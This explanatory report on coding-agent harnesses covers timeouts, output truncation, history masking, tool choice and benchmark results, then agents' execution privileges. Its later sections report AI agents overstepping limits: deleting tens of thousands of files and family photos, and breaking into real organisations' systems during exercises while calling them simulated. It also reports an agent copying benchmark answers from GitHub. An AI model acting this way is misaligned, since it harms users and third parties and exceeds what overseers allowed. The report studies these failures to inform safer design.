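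An error message should also suggest only actions that the model can take. CleverThis' *feat(agents): allow per-invocation timeout override on shell/http tools* (2026) describes a small project whose error message advised increasing a configuration value, which the model couldn't change during a run. The model instead wrote the word "timeout" and a number into its call, which corrupted the command. The developers fixed this by letting the model request a longer limit for one call, with a default maximum of 120 seconds.

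### Limits on a whole run

A time limit on each command doesn't stop an agent from issuing hundreds of commands. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each SWE-agent run a $4 budget for model usage, which paid for about 30 to 40 turns with GPT-4 Turbo. When a run exceeded the budget, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made.

Successful runs usually ended well before that point, with medians of 12 steps and $1.21, while unsuccessful runs had means of 21 steps and $2.52. Comparing medians with means exaggerates the gap in steps here, since the mean for successful runs was 14.7.

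The paper also counts how the runs on the full benchmark ended:

| How the run ended (GPT-4 Turbo) | Runs | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent submitted | 1,589 | 266 | 16.7% |
| The budget ran out | 678 | 20 | 2.9% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, although the paper's text gives 14.3% and 3.1%. Automatic submission was worthwhile because it accounted for 20 of the 286 solved tasks.

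Yang and colleagues suspect that a larger budget would not have helped much. The counts alone don't prove this, since nobody knows what a run that stopped at $4 would have achieved with $8. If the runs that hit the limit had eventually done as well as the others, SWE-agent would have solved about 16.5% of the benchmark instead of 12.5%. That estimate is high, because hard tasks are more likely to use up the budget. The researchers also observed that agents rarely changed their approach late in a run and instead kept making local edits.

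*Inside the Scaffold* cites two later studies of failed runs. One found that they were 12% to 82% longer than successful runs, and the other found that they used up to four times the resources. These results don't show that long runs cause failure. A limit based on GPT-4 Turbo may also be too strict for newer models that can make use of more steps.

An equal cost limit also gives more expensive models less opportunity to work on each task. Claude 3 Opus was more expensive to run than GPT-4 Turbo, and slightly more than half of its runs ended at the $4 limit, compared with about 30% for GPT-4 Turbo.

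A step limit avoids this problem, although steps can vary greatly in cost. Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent has both kinds of limit. Docker recommends always setting a maximum number of iterations for agents with a shell, and says 20 to 50 is typical for development work.

Some harnesses also check for repeated actions. OpenClaw can detect loops of tool calls that make no progress, but this feature is off by default. Swif recommends turning it on, but notes that legitimate retries or repeated checks on a slow job can look like a loop.

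None of these limits on a run restricts what a single command can do. In its first step, a model can use a few tokens to issue a command that deletes a folder, and a program can run for hours without adding to the bill for the model during that time.

### Cutting a long output

When an output is too long, a harness can keep the start, the end or both. It can also save the full text to a file, or show none of it, as SWE-agent does when a search finds more than 50 results.

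Suppose the agent sets up the web shop and runs its tests with one command, which prints 1,000 lines. The first 400 lines list installed packages. Line 420 reads:

`ERROR: prices.csv not found, table "prices" not created`

The tests start anyway, and 90 of them fail with the message `no such table: prices`. The rest of the output consists of these failures and a final count. The harness shows at most 200 lines:

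| Rule | What the model sees | What it might do next |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Lines 1–200, about packages | Run the tests again to find out whether they passed |
| Keep the end | Lines 801–1,000, with many similar failures | Rewrite the database query, which was correct |
| Keep both | Lines 1–100 and 901–1,000 | Make the same mistake |
| Save to a file | A short preview and the file's path | Search the file for "ERROR" and find line 420 |
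| Refuse | A notice that the output is too long | Run the tests again and stop at the first failure |

Keeping the end of the output is a reasonable default for tests, because test programs usually print a summary last. With a compiler, the first error often causes the others, so the start may be more useful. Keeping both ends covers these two cases but not an error in the middle.

Saving the full text works best in this example, though it takes another turn and the model has to choose a suitable search. Refusing to return the output does little harm for a text search, which takes a moment to repeat. It works poorly for a three-minute test suite, and worse for a command that sends emails or changes a database, because the agent may have to run the command again to see what it did.

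Claude Code applies different rules to success and failure. Anthropic documents the following defaults:

- After a success, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, the harness saves it to a file and gives the model the path and a short preview from the start.
- After a failure, the model receives up to about 10,000 characters. If the output is longer, it gets an excerpt from the start and the end, without a file path.

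In the shop example the tests fail, so the second rule would apply to a long output. The model would get no path to a full log when one would be most useful. It can still rerun the tests and save the output itself.

The harness also needs a rule for which exit codes count as failures. `grep` returns exit code 1 when it finds no match, which is often a valid result. Claude Code makes an exception for `grep` and several other commands, but it treats exit code 1 from any other command as a failure, so `cmp`, for example, is reported as failing when two files differ.

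A model can also shorten the output itself, for example with `pytest | tail -20`, which prints only the last 20 lines. By default, bash then reports the exit code of `tail`, so a failed test run looks like a success to the harness. The model can add code that restores the exit code of `pytest`, but Claude Code can't fully parse one common way of doing this, so it stops such commands at the timeout instead of moving them to the background.

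An empty output can also mislead the model. When a command prints nothing, SWE-agent inserts a fixed sentence saying that the command ran successfully. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the harness does this regardless of the exit code, so it would report a silent failure as a success. Including the exit code in every observation would avoid this.

### Removing old observations

Even short outputs add up, because the harness normally resends every earlier observation at each turn. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment with SWE-agent in which observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

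The original SWE-agent keeps the last five observations in full and replaces each older one with a single line with the amount of text removed. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning and commands. This saves tokens and prevents the model from relying on an old view of a file it has since edited.

Suppose an agent runs 20 commands, each observation has 2,000 tokens, and the harness queries the model after every command. The first query contains one observation, the second contains two, and so on. With the full history, the harness sends

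2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,000 × 210 = 420,000

observation tokens. If it keeps only five observations, the count stops growing at the fifth query:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 15 × 5) = 2,000 × 90 = 180,000.

The one-line replacements add a little to this. The first total grows with the square of the number of steps and the second grows linearly, so the difference increases quickly in longer runs. After 100 steps, the totals are 10.1 million and 980,000.

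The evidence that collapsing also improves results is limited. In the ablations by Yang and colleagues, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite with the last five observations and 15.0% with the full history, a difference of nine tasks, or only 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors by the earlier estimates. Their smaller experiment on 37 development tasks gives some support. The shorter history did better in seven of eight paired comparisons, four for each model, and the exception was with Claude 3 Opus. But all eight pairs used the same 37 tasks, so they aren't independent evidence.

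### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching lets model providers store their processing of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. It suits an agent that only adds to its history. If the harness changes an old observation, the provider has to process everything after that point again.

SWE-agent's rule changes one observation at every turn after the fifth. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the observations in the example above cost as much as 78,000 tokens at the normal price with the full history, because 40,000 tokens are new and 380,000 are cached. With collapsing, they cost as much as 162,000, because 160,000 tokens need processing again and 20,000 are cached.

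Collapsing therefore cuts the number of tokens sent by more than half but about doubles the cost. On these assumptions, it saves money only in runs of more than 76 steps. A harness can reduce the extra cost by collapsing many observations at once, so that it changes the history less often.

This may be one reason some newer harnesses leave the history unchanged. mini-SWE-agent keeps all of it, according to Barbaste and colleagues. A later SWE-agent configuration, quoted in *SWE agent DEEP DIVE*, replaces the original's rule about five observations with a cache-control step.

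### Masking or summarising

A harness can have a model summarise old observations instead of deleting them. Lindenbauer and colleagues compared both methods with keeping the full history, using SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 250 turns per run.

- **Masking** replaced every observation before the last ten with a short placeholder. As in the original SWE-agent, the reasoning and commands remained.
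- **Summarising** waited until 31 turns had accumulated, then replaced the oldest 21 with a summary. The summary also covered the model's reasoning and commands, and later summaries incorporated earlier ones.

Summarising limits the prompt's length, while masking only slows its growth. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets. "Thinking" means the model could write out its reasoning before replying.

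| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

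Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five setups, and was the cheapest method in four. It saved little with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, where the runs were shorter. Summarising was usually a little more expensive, partly because generating the summaries cost money. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

The effect on success is less consistent. For the first four setups, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the agent solved 20 fewer tasks with masking and 45 fewer with summarising than it did with the full history. The researchers mark both losses as statistically significant, which conflicts with their general statement that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate.

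The study supports trying masking before building a more complicated summary system, but it doesn't show that either is harmless. It also doesn't confirm the 2024 suggestion that a shorter history improves results. How much money another developer would save depends on the length of the runs and the discount for cached text.

Developers haven't settled on one method for shortening the history. *Inside the Scaffold* found seven strategies among 13 agents. Lindenbauer and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which deleting old turns entirely was more efficient than summarising them and gave similar results.

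### What shortened output can hide

Truncating output can remove important warnings. Suppose a command that installs the shop exits successfully after printing 50,000 characters, and a line in the middle warns that it has replaced the existing settings file. In Claude Code, the model would receive a preview of the beginning of the output, without the warning, and the path to the full text. Because the command succeeded, little would prompt the model to open that file.

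Old warnings can also disappear. Suppose the agent reads a project file at step 3 that warns against running the tests on the live database. SWE-agent's original rule removes that text after step 8, so the warning remains only if the model repeated it in its own reasoning. A summary might preserve the warning, omit it or get it wrong. Masking and summarising, as Lindenbauer and colleagues define them, both keep the user's original request in full, so a restriction stated there is less likely to be lost than one in a file.

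If the log contains only what the model received, a person who checks the agent's work later may also miss the warning about the settings file. If it contains only the full output, the reviewer can see the warning but may wrongly assume that the model received it. A useful log therefore needs both the complete output and the exact text sent to the model at each turn.

Background commands are harder to investigate because their output may be in a separate file that the harness later deletes. By default, OpenClaw deletes the output of completed commands after 30 minutes. Swif warns employers that this output is not a substitute for security logs and can contain passwords and access tokens. Keeping complete logs helps investigators, but it also gives attackers another place to steal these secrets from.

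## Whether special tools still beat a plain shell

SWE-agent's search, viewing and editing commands beat a plain shell in 2024, when the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Later models write shell commands much better, and two of the SWE-agent researchers, Lieret and Jimenez (2026), write in *mini-swe-agent* that much of the earlier work on interfaces is "not needed at all to build a useful agent". They still recommend SWE-agent for experiments with different tools or with ways of shortening the history.

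The dispute involves three separate claims about special tools:

- They raise the success rate.
- They lower the cost.
- They make an agent's actions easier to restrict and review.

Evidence that special tools help an agent solve more tasks doesn't show that they also save money or make the agent safer. An edit tool may save money even if it doesn't help the agent solve more tasks, and a tool that costs more may be worth having if it keeps the agent out of the wrong folder.

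### Scores with bash alone

Anthropic's 49% on SWE-bench Verified, which beat the previous best of 45% in January 2025, came from an agent with bash and an edit tool. Six months later, the SWE-bench team announced 65% for mini-SWE-agent, which has only bash. Scores with the same agent have since risen with each generation of models:

| Model | Date | Tester | Score with bash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
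| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Vals AI | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | SWE-bench team | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Vals AI | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | Vals AI | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By September 2026 | Vals AI | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | Vals AI | 97.0% |

The first four dates refer to the model versions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, published its results on its own SWE-bench page. The two results for Gemini 3 Pro differ by more than two points, although both testers used mini-SWE-agent.

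The "bash only" leaderboard exists because a high score on the main one may come from an elaborate harness. The SWE-bench team states that it doesn't tune mini-SWE-agent for higher scores. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and cost considerably less. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, values these results because they don't come from the companies that make the models.

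These scores show that a strong model can do very well on this benchmark without special tools. Such tools might still help, but the leaderboard has no results for the same model with them.

### Changing only the tools

Two experiments from 2026 do make that comparison. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, switched tools on and off inside Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). Each agent worked in three conditions:

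- **Default.** The agent had all its usual tools.
- **Bash.** The agent had a shell and read-only tools for viewing and searching files, but no edit tools.
- **Code only.** The agent had a single tool, which ran Python and bash code in a lasting session.

In each condition, the agents attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, three times each. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, with about 100 tasks of each kind, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of a few points.

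The costs differed more. On the SWE-bench tasks, both agents were cheaper with their default tools than with bash. Codex cost 4.8% more with bash, a small but statistically significant difference. On the computation tasks, bash was cheaper. This makes sense if edit tools mainly save effort when there are files to edit.

The code-only condition did best overall. The table compares its cost with that of the cheaper of the other two conditions:

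| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 24.6% cheaper | 6.7% cheaper (could be chance) |
| SWE-bench | 14.4% more expensive (could be chance) | 19.9% cheaper |

Codex saved money on SWE-bench because one script could do the work of several tool calls. It made 17.1 calls per run instead of 22.9, and its scripts kept the longest outputs shorter. Claude Code didn't combine operations like this. It had to write every edit as a Python program, and it produced 40% more output tokens. Most of its extra cost came from tasks that at least one condition usually failed. On tasks that all three conditions usually solved, the cost gap was only 4.1%.

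The restriction on Codex was weaker than the one on Claude Code because Codex has no setting that turns off its patch tool. The researchers instead told the model in the prompt not to use the tool, and it mostly complied. In one set of runs, it used the tool 344 times in the default condition, 7 times in the bash condition and 4 times in the code-only condition.

The second experiment looked at reliability. Xu and colleagues gave three models six different sets of tools and ran each combination ten times on 65 tasks, for a total of 11,700 runs. The average success rates were again similar. The researchers then measured how often a model would succeed several times in a row. If it solves a task in c of n runs, the chance that k runs picked from them all succeeded is

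pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a task nine times out of ten has a pass^5 of 126/252, or 50%. The measure therefore penalises even occasional failures.

Adding simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files improved this measure for all three models:

| Model | pass^9 with bash alone | pass^9 with simple tools added |
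|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% |

The weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, gained the most, probably because it made the most mistakes in bash. Its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and its malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01. But errors such as naming a file that doesn't exist rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools report mistakes that a shell command can hide.

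The evidence for the two stronger models is thin, because their gains are equivalent to about one and two tasks out of 65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained more from a search tool that takes questions in plain English than from the simple tools.

The simple tools lowered the cost for Qwen3Coder-30B but raised it for the stronger models, which would otherwise have combined several operations in one bash command. Agents that could only write Python needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with bash, at a similar success rate. Both experiments suggest that tools save money when they let a model do more per turn. SWE-agent's commands can do that when one of them replaces several shell commands, but they can make a model do less per turn if it already writes long shell commands.

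Xu and colleagues deliberately chose tools that do only what bash can already do. Tools that supply new information might help more. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes an agent with an index of the codebase's structure. The agent spent about 21% less per solved task than OpenCode, mainly because it solved more tasks. But the two agents ran in different harnesses, so the index may not explain the whole gap.

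### Comparing whole harnesses

Other comparisons keep the model but change the entire harness, including the prompt and the limits. Vals AI tested two models both in mini-SWE-agent and in their makers' own products. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, did something similar on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a terminal. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the cost per task in brackets where available:

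| Benchmark | Model | Shell only | Maker's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% ($1.92) | 85.8% ($0.67) |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% ($1.36) | 76.4% ($0.65) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

On Verified, using the plain shell solved more tasks but cost two to three times as much. GPT-5.5 solved 31 more tasks with the shell, a lead of about 2.4 standard errors if one treats the two sets of tasks as separate, so the lead is probably real. But the model also worked for about seven minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent and under two minutes in Codex, and the extra time may explain the lead.

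On SWE-Bench Pro, Codex beat the plain shell with all three models. The gap was small for the largest model and very large for the smaller two, which fits the finding that weaker models depend more on their tools. OpenAI's models may also be better at using OpenAI's own harness. Claude showed no such pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's terminal-only harness, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

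The two testers used different benchmarks, models and shell-only harnesses, so their results don't contradict each other. But the results do show that one pair of scores isn't enough to determine whether special tools still beat a plain shell.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a larger comparison on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. They tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in two harnesses with tools for reading, searching and editing:

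| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Neither special tools nor a plain shell has a consistent advantage. Inkling did worst in Pi, which has the extra tools, and did nearly as well with bash alone as in OpenCode. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These shares come from models that solved nearly every task, so the harness could make little difference.

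Token use again varied more than success, but only for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. Some differences had nothing to do with tools. For instance, mini-SWE-agent stopped every command after 30 seconds, and Pi and OpenCode lost 13 runs because the version of Node they installed, the program that runs JavaScript, differed from the grader's.

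Harnesses that all have special tools can also differ in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, with the same models and a similar number of turns. Most of the differences in success could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) also found large cost differences between seven harnesses when all used ordinary command-line tools, though it tested only one software task. A developer may therefore save more money by examining what the harness sends to the model than by adding or removing tools.

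### Growing a harness from bash

The strongest recent case for going beyond a plain shell comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They began with an agent whose only tool was a shell and had other agents improve its harness automatically. The model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. Each round went as follows:

1. The coding agent attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, at least twice each.
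2. A second agent read the records and looked for the causes of success and failure.
3. A third agent edited the harness. For every edit, it predicted which tasks would start to pass and which might start to fail.
4. The next round tested these predictions, and the system reversed edits that hadn't worked.

After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9%. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers added each part of the final harness to the original one separately:

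| Version | Score on Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|
| Original, shell only | 69.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| With all four | 77.0% |

The memory is a set of 12 lessons from earlier tasks, such as checking that a program is fast enough by a safe margin. The middleware is code that runs between the model's turns and makes the agent check its work before finishing. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the full version's 7.3, because several parts make the agent repeat the same checks.

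The new tool is still a shell, but it has grown to 1,364 lines of code and automatically shows the model hints from files near each command. This result supports giving the model better feedback, one of SWE-agent's four principles, but it doesn't necessarily support adding separate commands for search and editing.

These gains are also uncertain. The full gain is about six or seven tasks out of 89, or 1.1 standard errors if one treats the two sets of tasks as separate. The new tools alone added three tasks. The system also chose its best version by its score on the same 89 tasks, which biases that score upward.

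SWE-bench Verified is a better test because its tasks were not used to develop the harness. The finished harness solved 75.6% of them, compared with 75.2% for the original shell-only agent, a difference of two tasks in 500. The benefit that lasted there was a 12% reduction in token use. (Barbaste and colleagues give the new harness's score on this benchmark as 71.9%, but that is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.) With models from three other companies, the new harness raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points, though again on the tasks used to develop it.

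Live-SWE-agent, released in November 2025, makes the choice between a shell and special tools less clear-cut because it starts with a few basic tools, such as bash, and writes others while it works on a task.

### How many tools builders provide

mini-SWE-agent has one tool, but most builders still offer special tools. Among the 13 agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, the number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, a research system. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 in Claude Code, which doesn't load all their descriptions at the start.

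These tool counts are a poor measure of how much help a model gets. Aider has no tools because the user chooses the files, but its edit formats are a detailed interface. A single shell tool can do most of what dozens of narrow tools can. *Inside the Scaffold* found that every agent whose model acts on its own can read, search, edit and run code, however many tools it has.

The popularity of large harnesses isn't evidence that they have a higher success rate. Barbaste and colleagues argue that production harnesses differ from mini-SWE-agent mainly in safety, error recovery, cost management and extensibility, not in how many tasks they complete. This is a plausible explanation of why companies build large harnesses, but they did not run a benchmark to test whether those harnesses work better.

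### What SWE-bench Verified can still measure

By the end of 2026, SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good test of the strongest models. Vals AI archived its leaderboard for the benchmark because scores had saturated. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so better tools could raise its score by at most three percentage points. The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether tools help with long projects, because most of its tasks are short. In Vals AI's breakdown, 455 take less than an hour and only three take more than four hours.

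Some of the grading is wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own SWE-bench evaluations, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

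The audit makes the latest scores look suspicious. If 82 tasks have faulty tests and Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, it must have passed at least 67 of the tasks with faulty tests. It could have done this without cheating, because a faulty test may reject only some correct solutions. But we would also expect this result if the model had seen the original fixes in its training data. Dan and colleagues write that such contamination has become difficult to rule out.

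Contamination probably makes the difference between special tools and a plain shell look smaller, because an agent hardly needs to search if its model has memorised the fix. It doesn't obviously favour either side, since the model has memorised the same fixes with or without special tools. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by using SWE-bench Live, which collects newer issues.

Agents can also look up the answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved on SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Scores from harnesses with different network access are therefore not comparable.

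The replacement benchmark is already nearly saturated, with the best system solving 99.4% of the tasks on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. A subset of 51 hard tasks still separates weaker models from stronger ones, but not the top four systems from each other. Benchmarks like these can still measure differences in cost, and in success among smaller models.

### Tools that are easier to check

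None of these experiments tested the third claim, that special tools make actions easier to restrict and review. Yang, Yu and Desell turned off the permission prompts and sandboxes of both products so the agents could run unattended.

An edit tool call is easier to check than a bash command. The call names the file and contains the new text, so a short rule can check whether the file is in a permitted folder. To check a bash command the same way, the harness has to work out what the command will do, which is hard if it starts another program. But an agent that also has an unrestricted shell can still bypass the rule.

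Saving money can also make an agent's actions harder to review. The code-only condition saved money by putting several operations into one script, but a person who approves that script has to judge all of them at once. Strong models take more turns when they use separate tool calls, but a rule or a person can stop the agent at each turn. A developer may therefore have good reason to pay for special tools when the agent works on files that matter, even if a plain shell solves as many tasks.

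## What an agent can reach, and damage without an attacker

An agent with a shell can usually do far more than its task requires. A developer who asks it to fix a rounding error in a web shop wants a few lines changed in one file, but the agent may also be able to delete the project, read saved passwords and empty the customer database. An agent's execution privilege is everything its commands can technically read, change or contact.

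The operating system decides what a program may do mainly from the user account that started it, and an agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's own account. The user's request doesn't change these permissions. An instruction such as "don't touch the live database" may change which commands the model writes, but if the model writes a command that touches the database anyway, the command will still work.

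### What a shell inherits

| What the agent can reach | Why it can | A possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The account can change most of the developer's files, inside and outside the project | A cleanup removes family photos |
| Saved credentials | Programs keep passwords and access tokens in settings files and environment variables, so that nobody has to retype them | A test charges a real credit card |
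| The network | The machine can contact public websites and often the company's internal servers | A script emails real customers |
| Version history | Git keeps it in a folder inside the project | A command that deletes the project also deletes its history |
| Production systems, meaning the servers and databases that customers use | The developer has the credentials to maintain them | A test empties the live database |

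An agent can combine these kinds of access. If it finds a database password in a settings file and has a network connection, it can change data on a machine it could not otherwise reach. A copy of the project on another server is safer than the local history, unless the agent also has credentials to overwrite that copy.

A harmless request can lead to a dangerous command. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a document about the model's risks, that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide operations that destroy data.

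### Mistakes and recklessness

Agents can cause damage even when no attacker has planted text to mislead them. Sometimes the agent is wrong about its environment, such as which folder it is in. In other cases it goes ahead despite having good reason to expect harm or an explicit instruction not to act. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company uses "reckless" to mean ignoring "commonsensical or explicitly stated safety constraints".

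Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up the shop's test folder. The folder contains old test files and a link called `images`, which leads to the product photos on the live website. Deleting the link itself would do no harm. But the agent's cleanup program follows the link and deletes the photos. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the agent had to go on:

| What the agent had to go on | Judgement |
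|---|---|
| It had seen only the folder's name | A mistake, though a careless one |
| It had seen the link and wrongly concluded that the photos were test copies | A mistake, if the evidence supported that conclusion |
| It had noted that the photos might be live, and deleted them without checking | Reckless |
| The developer had told it to leave the live photos alone, and it knew that these were the live photos | Knowingly exceeding the task |

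The first row is the hardest to judge. Nobody can check everything before every command, but listing the links in a folder takes one command, and deleting the only copy of a photo is permanent. An agent that skips such a quick check before an irreversible step is close to reckless, even if it had no specific warning.

The photos are gone in all four cases, so an investigator needs a log of what the model received to tell the cases apart. Better information can prevent a mistake, but it may not stop an agent that carries on despite a warning. Making the live photos read-only prevents the loss in every case.

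### The 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on Windows in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says that the account comes from this one user, who has since deleted the post. Although several news sites covered the story, Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

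The developer had the agent repairing software that analyses old stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The trouble began when the agent had to rebuild a testing environment. Antipov describes this job as refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project, and gives the fullest account of what followed:

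1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place.
2. It wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.
3. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.
4. By the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions themselves alone but went through them into subfolders of the live project and deleted what it found there.
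5. When the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something.

The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, and the developer considers the rest, about 87%, live. The deletions also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

On this account, the deletion resulted from a mistake about the environment. Removing the old mirror was a reasonable way to do the job, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent knew where the junctions led. It was still careless to run a new, untested deletion script on the only copy of a project.

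A current backup on another machine would have limited the loss most reliably, because it works whatever the cause. A sandbox could have prevented the loss if it had let the script write only to the mirror, but not if it had allowed changes anywhere in the project. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't support Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

A trial run that only listed the files would also have given a clear warning, because it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained. A time limit would probably not have helped, because the script finished within Claude Code's default limit of two minutes.

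### Other accidental deletions

A case involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is better documented because the company investigated it. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to point the environment variable for the user's home folder to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home folder, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

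The details of individual GPT-5.6 cases still come from the affected users. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported losing nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't asked for. Shumer's case fits Sottiaux's explanation, while Lemos's seems to involve a different error.

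Docker describes two earlier cases with Claude products, both also based on a user's report. In one, from November 2025, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named with the shell's abbreviation for the home folder. When the agent later tried to remove that folder, the shell interpreted the name as the home folder and deleted the home folder instead.

In early 2026, Nick Davidov, an investor, used Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. This broke an explicit limit, but the outcome alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent disregarded the limit or mistook the folder for temporary files.

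### Tests that reached real systems

The most detailed evidence on recklessness is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It covers four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All took place during security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet.

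This was a mismatch between what the prompt described and what the models could reach. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the models also received evidence that the systems were real, and they responded to it differently:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It put a malicious package in the public repository for Python software and entered a security company's live database, while describing its surroundings as simulated |
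| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that a company was real, assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It entered unrelated accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task |

In its first public report on the incidents, in July, Anthropic described three of them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It now considers that description too generous. Its September assessment describes "biased reasoning", meaning the models read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", meaning they were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

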